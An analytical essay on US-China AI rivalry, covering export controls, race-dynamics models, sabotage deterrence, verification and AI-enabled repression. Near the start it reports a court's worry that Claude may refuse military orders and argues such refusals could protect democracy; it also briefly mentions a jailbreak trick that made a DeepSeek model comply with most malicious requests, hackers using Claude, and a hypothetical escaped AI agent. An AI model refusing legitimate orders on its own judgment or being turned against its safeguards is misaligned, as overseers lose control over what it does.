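It is hard to imagine a Chinese AI company publicly refusing the PLA, suing it and winning in one of two courts, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. But Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the Pentagon can do. By May it had agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. Neither court had to decide whether the military may use AI to analyse data it has bought about Americans.

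AI models may not obey every order. In the appeals court's ruling, the majority worried that a model might refuse one, because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude before delivering it. A model that can refuse orders could restore some of the protection a democracy loses when it replaces soldiers and analysts with AI. But a private company would have chosen what the model refuses, and a government that dislikes those choices can buy a model with fewer restrictions.

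### Is the focus on China misleading?

Some critics think warnings about Chinese AI mainly serve the companies that issue them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win regulation that would hurt its open-model competitors. Trump adviser David Sacks has made a similar charge.

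Others object that it is nationalistic to focus on authoritarian states. They point out that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, while other countries need to know whether it is aggressive. They also argue that dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies makes an AI arms race more likely. If each side builds weapons because it fears the other, both can end up less safe, which scholars of international relations call the security dilemma.

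That objection is strongest when the danger is conquest. Democracies have rarely fought each other, but they have often attacked other kinds of state. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and went to war with Iran in 2026. It also has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so if a lead in AI allows one country to dominate the rest, the United States is currently best placed to do it. The objection is weaker when the danger is repression, because the people most at risk from the CCP's surveillance are Chinese, and worrying about them is not nationalism.

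Someone who worries about the CCP can also worry about the US government. Amodei ranks competitive democracies second among the actors he fears, and he wants a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against Americans. Anthropic also took a financial risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes Anthropic's evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Commercial self-interest doesn't easily explain the refusal, although a reputation for having principles also has commercial value.

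Amodei applies different rules at home and abroad. He considers mass surveillance and propaganda illegitimate when a democracy uses them on its own citizens, but he wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which is close to what the Chinese government says it fears.

### How the danger looks from Beijing

In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned that AI could threaten the country's political security, which includes the Communist Party's hold on power. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reports that his article in a state-run magazine described foreign actors using deepfakes of senior officials to destabilise Chinese society. He also worried about large-scale espionage and American models that are good at hacking, including Claude Mythos. He pointed to the American and Israeli war with Iran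 as evidence of how quickly AI was changing warfare.

Beijing rejects the idea that its own AI is the threat. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" could make it harder for countries to cooperate on regulating AI. The party-run Global Times called Amodei's plan to contain Chinese AI an "unrealistic delusion". Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" at a conference in Malaysia and said China would never let any country achieve AI dominance, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao does not speak for the government, but his complaint is common in China.

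The US and Chinese governments both have evidence for their fears of each other. US officials can point to Chinese hackers who used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and to the PLA's requests for deepfake software. Chinese officials see a rival that has most of the world's AI chips, restricts China's supply of them and has already used language models to choose targets in a war. Chip controls that US officials see as defensive can look to Chinese officials like preparation for an attack, or at least an attempt to keep China weak.

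Chen and Amodei also disagree about what deserves protection. To Chen, an accurate report about corruption among party leaders could be as dangerous as a deepfake, since either might weaken the party. Amodei wants democracies to use AI to get uncensored information into autocracies. He would see that as helping Chinese citizens, but Chen would probably see it as an attack on the state. This disagreement would remain even if China and the democracies promised not to invade or hack each other.

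China and the United States may have more in common on the risk of AI that nobody controls. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee released in September 2025, warns that people could lose control of advanced AI. Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has joined Western researchers in signing statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that give the same warning. But neither the framework nor the statements commit China to slowing down, and Beijing could take the risk seriously and still race ahead for fear that Washington would build advanced AI first.

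## What could reduce the danger, and at what cost?

No single measure would deal with both dangers. Export controls, alliances and threats of sabotage could make it harder for one state to dominate the others, but they would do little for people already living under an authoritarian government. Measures against repression are weaker, because the government responsible for it also controls the police, the courts and the internet.

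### Export controls in December 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the last big extension under President Biden, which added high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment.

President Trump's administration at first relaxed the rules, and in January 2026 it began to consider licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. The conditions included independent testing in the United States, a limit on shipments to China of half of Nvidia's American sales, and a 25% tariff (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s. An H200 has about the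 same computing power as an H100, so that order would have roughly doubled China's AI compute. But Beijing indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional cases, and Nvidia has now stopped selling the H200 to China (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

Until November, Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. Under a new rule described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply a datacentre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s and lists Russia, Iran and North Korea among the other countries. At 40% of their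 peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to do 10^26 operations, so a company that stayed under the limit could not train a frontier model that needs that much computing.

The rule also covers chips already in use, and operators with such customers have 90 days to get a licence. But Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will judge applications case by case, so the administration could still allow large rentals.

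Congress may soon go further. On December 3, the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to add three bills, none of them law yet, to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to track their location or the owner's inventory. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had helped draft the bills but had not endorsed them.

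The third bill, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking machines. American companies already can't service their machines in China's advanced chip factories, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The bill would give allies 150 days to match American rules. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign products that use American technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Negotiators have since dropped an outright ban on servicing, so ASML would need American permission to service its machines. The bill could still cause friction with the Netherlands, since ASML expects to earn about 20% of its revenue in China this year.

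The MATCH Act would also prevent a future president from lifting the existing equipment controls without Congress. This would make it harder for a president to give up the controls for a trade deal, but also harder to offer to lift them in return for Chinese concessions on AI.

These rules will achieve little if smugglers can ignore them. Anthropic cites a case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In the week that senators questioned its chief executive about smuggling, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can locate the chips. Nvidia and other companies had previously argued that such tracking might be technically impossible.

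### Do the controls help China's chip industry?

Ding argues in ChinAI that export controls encourage China to develop its own advanced chips and a supply chain that future controls can't reach. Anthropic replies that Beijing started its big chip programmes years before the controls and still can't make enough good chips. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. The executive wanted more chips, so isn't a neutral source.

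Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 supports both sides of the debate over banning chip sales to China. It suggests that China would try to become self-sufficient even if it could buy American chips. But Beijing presumably held back partly to save customers for Huawei, and an American ban also keeps those customers for Huawei.

How much this matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives by 2028, China will probably not have replaced the missing chips in time. If it arrives in the late 2030s, the United States may have gained a temporary advantage but lost its influence over China's chip supply by the time that influence matters most. Ding expects the slower timeline. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up is some evidence against him, but his argument is mostly about how slowly economies and armies adopt a technology, which METR didn't measure.

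### A coalition of democracies

Amodei wants democracies to turn these national controls into a common policy. Members of his proposed coalition would share chips and chipmaking machines freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also share intelligence and defend each other with AI-run cyberdefences and drones. To join, a government would have to reject AI-powered repression and accept safeguards at home, such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against its own people. Amodei hopes the benefits would attract more countries until, ideally, the whole world had joined.

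The European Union has used membership in a similar way. Several countries in central and eastern Europe reformed their courts and governments to get in, but Hungary weakened its courts after joining, when the EU had less influence over it. A coalition that supplied chips might keep more of its influence, because members would need new chips every few years.

Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would be the hard cases, because they are autocracies but already buy American chips. They might buy from Huawei if the coalition kept them out, but if it let them in without real reforms, it would be supplying the kind of government it was supposed to oppose. The United States might have trouble meeting the standard too, since its agencies buy Americans' data in bulk, a practice Amodei wants to stop.

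Software would also be harder than chips to divide between the two sides. Ding points out that the American company Perplexity has offered its customers a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, so American products already depend partly on Chinese AI.

### Would a longer lead make AI safer?

Anthropic argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to set rules for AI. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would be reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also thinks safety talks with China would go better if the United States were well ahead.

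Chinese companies seem less careful than American ones. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by last year, according to Anthropic. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A longer American lead would mean that the most capable models came from companies that test more, but it would not make the Chinese models any safer.

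A lead in AI gives a country more time for safety only if it is willing to slow down. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump said that the United States was ahead by at least a year, considerably more than most measurements suggest. But he treated this lead as a reason to keep going, and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Miles Brundage, writing in Kreps and colleagues, says that commercial rivalry among American companies already leads them to cut corners on safety, and a two-year lead over China would not end that rivalry.

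The best-known model of such a race, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows when a lead helps. Each team has a certain ability and chooses a level of care from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care finishes first. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, nothing if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much a team would hate to see its rival win.

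Suppose there are two teams that know each other's ability, and the leader's ability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses care s, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own care to just under s − Δ. Overtaking would then be worth about s − Δ points to the second team, and staying behind would be worth (1 − e)s. The second team will overtake if:

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e

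The leader can safely raise its care only as far as its lead divided by the enmity, Δ/e. If the lead is 0.4 and the enmity is 0.8, the leader chooses a care level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.6 would raise the care level to 0.75. But if the policies that increased the lead also raised the enmity to 1, the care level would be only 0.6. An enmity of 1 means that a government considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster, which is roughly how some people in Washington and Beijing talk about each other.

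This partly supports both Anthropic and its critics. A longer lead makes the leader more careful, but hostility makes it less careful, and chip controls may increase both the lead and the hostility. Ding also cites the same paper's finding that extra teams can make the race safer when teams differ greatly in ability, so pushing China out would not necessarily reduce the danger.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger tends to grow when teams know more about each other's progress, partly because a leading team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume as Brundage, thinks that a faster and more open race could be more stable, because governments would be less likely to misjudge each other. These arguments are about different dangers, so openness could prevent a war caused by misjudgment and still make AI accidents more likely.

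### When is it rational to race?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume a race, while Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model when two countries would choose to race. Each country can develop AGI carefully or race, which means moving faster and taking more risks. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either country races, both lose c because of the extra risk of catastrophe. A careful country has a probability x of beating a racing one, and if both make the same choice, they have equal chances of getting AGI first.

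Racing pays, whatever the other country does, if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 25%. The left side is then 2, so the result depends on whether the cost is above or below 2.

| A country's choice | Its rival's choice | Its expected payoff if c = 1 | Its expected payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6 | 6 |
| Race | Careful | 7 | 5 |
| Careful | Race | 3 | 1 |
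| Race | Race | 5 | 3 |

When the cost is 1, each country does better by racing, so both race and get 5 points instead of 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 3, neither country wants to race if it trusts the other to be careful, but each still races if it expects the other to. An agreement could then last if each side could check what the other was doing.

In this model, the worse a government thinks it would be to live in a world led by its rival, the lower B is and the more attractive racing becomes. Warnings about authoritarian AI could therefore make a race more likely, even if they are accurate. Evidence that AI might escape everyone's control would raise c and make a race less likely.

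Abraham and colleagues assume that one racing country is as dangerous as two. If two were more dangerous, a country would have more reason to hold back even when its rival was racing.

Governments can usually cooperate more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly, because each can punish the other later for cheating. AGI makes this harder because its arrival would end those repeated dealings. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, governments can expect an average of 19 more years of ordinary benefits from cooperation. If the chance is 50%, they can expect only one. An agreement would therefore be easier to sustain now than when both governments think AGI is about to arrive.

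Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, reaches a gloomier result by allowing the United States and China to sabotage each other. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive attack all worsen the competition. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or AI that pursues the wrong goals.

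We can't use these models to estimate how likely a race is, because nobody knows the real values of A, B or c. But they show that governments' beliefs about the size of the prize and the danger could matter as much as the technology.

### Threatening sabotage

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project. They might first secretly corrupt its training runs, then destroy datacentres. No state would then try to dominate the others, because it would expect them to stop it.

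Since the United States is ahead in AI, MAIM would currently restrain Washington more than Beijing. It would protect democracies from an authoritarian leader only if China took the lead or ran a secret project that others discovered in time.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat would be credible. Neither country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. AI improves through many small steps, so there is no obvious point at which to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. A state that suspected an attack was coming might also race to build superintelligence in time to prevent it.

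Hacking would be a more believable threat than bombing, since it wouldn't require strikes on hundreds of buildings. But a victim that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary software fault won't be deterred, and one that recognises it may retaliate. Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues that threats of punishment work badly when the victim can't tell who attacked it.

Mazarr worries most about escalation, with each side watching the other for signs of a breakthrough and ready to attack at short notice. If there were a 5% chance each year that one of them wrongly concluded that the other had gone too far, the chance of at least one such mistake within ten years would be about 40%. Supporters of MAIM compare it to nuclear deterrence, but Mazarr points out that deterrence worked in the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able to.

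Part of this criticism assumes that progress will be gradual. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, a single breakthrough could matter more than Mazarr expects, and a rival would have a stronger reason to attack. But the rival would also have less time to find out what was happening, so detection would be even harder.

### Surviving a rival's lead

The "AGI Rideout" strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026, aims to ensure that the United States could survive whatever happened, rather than to win the AI race or stop it. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI weapons as they appeared. A rival that expected an attack to fail would have less reason to try one.

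Mazarr suggests a similar approach. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would spread out and protect its datacentres, keep backups, and prepare water, power and other services to keep working during a disruption. It would also keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind.

Such preparations would be useful against hackers, terrorists and AI accidents as well as China. They don't require anyone to detect a secret project or trust a rival, and they are less threatening than a plan to bomb datacentres. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that they could be a competitive advantage, because a country's long-run gain from AI is its benefits minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

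Nobody knows whether these defences would work against much better AI. If Amodei is right that they work only for a country whose AI is about as good as the attacker's, the United States would still have to stay close to the frontier, and smaller countries would have to depend on an ally that did. The strategy would also do nothing about repression, and an authoritarian state could use the same defences to protect the datacentres that it uses to watch its citizens.

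### What people chose in an exercise

RAND has tested how people might make these choices under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the Two Moonshots exercise, in which participants advised an imaginary president. They first learned that the CCP had approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have already reached AGI and asked the government for help.

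Participants did not settle on one strategy over six runs. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to obstruct its programme or speed up America's, while those more worried about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a big advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The same judgements determine whether countries race in Abraham and colleagues' model.

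Participants agreed more on what the government lacked, which was the ability to judge quickly whether a claim to have built AGI was true and whether the advantage would last. They were unsure of this even when the claim came from a company in their own country that was asking for their help. A government considering sabotage would have to make the same judgement about a foreign project whose developers were trying to hide it.

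Participants in the exercise often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, which would help American companies whether or not the Chinese programme succeeded. It can't reproduce the fear and domestic politics of a real crisis, so the results are better evidence of how people reason about the problem than of what a president would do.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

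At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and scheduled its next meeting for November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News reports that the two governments also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

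If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company and attacked American networks, for example, Beijing could use the channel to warn Washington that the attack was an accident, which might prevent retaliation. But neither country agreed to limit its AI or let anyone inspect it. They also made no such commitment in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

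United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. Governments have been meeting in Geneva since 2014, but those talks require consensus, so one country can block a treaty. The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to set up further consultations, with Russia, North Korea and Belarus voting against. China has said it would support a ban, but its 2022 proposal covered only weapons that are impossible to switch off and able to learn beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would restrict China very little.

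### What could inspectors check?

A ban on autonomous weapons would be very hard to verify. A drone that needs a person's approval for each attack can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could change the software after the inspectors left. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue more broadly, in Kreps and colleagues, that military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell what it was doing.

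One proposal is to make military AI recognisable. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on visible differences between military and civilian systems, such as special hardware or digital watermarks. Companies that took part would get access to government contracts and protected markets. This might help with weapons, but it would do little about repression, because police can use ordinary civilian models to read messages and write reports.

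Large datacentres are easier to check because they need a lot of electricity and specialised chips, and satellites can often see them. An agreement could limit the number of chips in one place or require hardware that reports how the owner is using them. Inspectors might still miss hidden datacentres, or discoveries that let a developer train a powerful model with far fewer chips.

Ding fears that chip controls will make this kind of agreement harder to reach. The United States wants to track chips to keep them out of China, and Esposito and Sergi report that concerns about Nvidia's tracking technology have already caused friction with Beijing. China is unlikely to accept tracking devices as a neutral way to verify an agreement if the technology was first used to enforce an American embargo against it.

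### Why a military lead does little for people under an autocracy

A democracy with better AI might stop an authoritarian state from conquering its neighbours. If Taiwan remained free, for instance, its 23 million people would avoid the surveillance that people in China live under. But a democracy's better AI would not weaken the Chinese police, who only need better tools than the people they watch.

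Export controls could reduce the amount of AI available to the police, but probably not by enough to prevent deep repression. By the earlier estimate, a country with a tenth of the world's AI chips could run 3 to 17 million agents at once. If tighter controls halved that number, China could still have one agent for every 165 to 930 people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about one full-time employee for every 180 people, and those employees could not work around the clock as agents can. China would need many of its chips for other work, but face recognition and simple censorship need much less computing power than a frontier agent.

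A foreign government could not easily use a lead in AI to free people living under authoritarian rule. China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so invading them would be extremely dangerous. Democracies could use AI for espionage and political influence inside these countries, as Amodei proposes, but that would give their rulers more reason to treat critics as foreign agents.

### Limits on sales, and companies that refuse

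Democracies can at least stop their own companies from helping with repression. In October 2019, the United States restricted exports to several Chinese surveillance companies over their role in Xinjiang. These included Hikvision, SenseTime and iFlyTek, the company that built Shanghai's court system. The companies lost access to some American parts but kept selling to the Chinese police. Since 2021, the European Union has required exporters to get a licence for some surveillance technology if they know the buyer may use it for repression.

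These rules don't bind China, which exports more AI surveillance technology than anyone else. The rules might do more good in partly democratic countries whose governments are still deciding what to buy. Richer democracies could offer such countries useful technology, like traffic management or crime analysis, with stricter limits on collecting and keeping data. The evidence on Huawei's projects suggests that equipment alone doesn't make a democracy repressive. Ding likewise quotes two scholars of internet governance who doubt that Chinese infrastructure will spread repression to governments that don't already want it.

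An AI company can close police forces' accounts or refuse to sell to them, as OpenAI has done with users who wanted help monitoring dissidents. But a police force that loses access to ChatGPT can download a Chinese model or an older American one, so refusals by American companies deny repressive governments only the best tools.

If developers stopped publishing model weights, police in poorer autocracies would find good models harder to get, but so would their opponents. A small model on a laptop can answer questions about Tiananmen Square without an internet connection, so censors can't see the conversation. Chinese police would be the least affected, because they can get models directly from Chinese companies.

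### Getting around censorship

A VPN encrypts a person's internet traffic and sends it through a server in another country, so the censor can't see which sites the person visits. Censors respond by blocking the server's address or learning to recognise the traffic. AI could help users disguise the traffic better or help censors detect it. Using a VPN can also attract attention, as it did in Xinjiang.

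Lack of access may not be the main reason people living under censorship don't read foreign news. In a study published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting around censorship. Nearly half didn't use them, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites. But when the researchers also temporarily encouraged students to read foreign news, many kept reading it after the encouragement ended. They became better informed and more critical of the Chinese government.

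This result is encouraging for people who want to send uncensored information into autocracies, but the study covered students at one elite university, and holding a critical opinion is much safer than joining a protest. Chatbots could worsen the lack of interest in foreign news, because a student who gets a quick, plausible answer from a censored model has less reason to look for a foreign newspaper.

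### A norm against AI-enabled totalitarianism

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls for an international norm against AI-enabled totalitarianism. He suggests that some uses of powerful AI for mass surveillance and propaganda, and some offensive uses of autonomous weapons, should count as crimes against humanity.

One objection to a norm against AI-enabled repression is that the worst offenders would ignore it. The International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, but he stayed in power. China, Russia and the United States are not members of the court. A norm would also have to distinguish repression from policing, which is difficult when a government can use the same cameras to find a murderer or a protester.

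But a norm can affect people other than the ruler. Engineers may refuse to work on a system that most of the world regards as criminal, banks may refuse to finance it, and suppliers may stop selling parts. Thermo Fisher promised to stop selling DNA sequencers in Xinjiang even though no treaty required it to. Such pressure works best on companies and countries that need foreign customers or approval, but China's surveillance companies have a very large customer at home.
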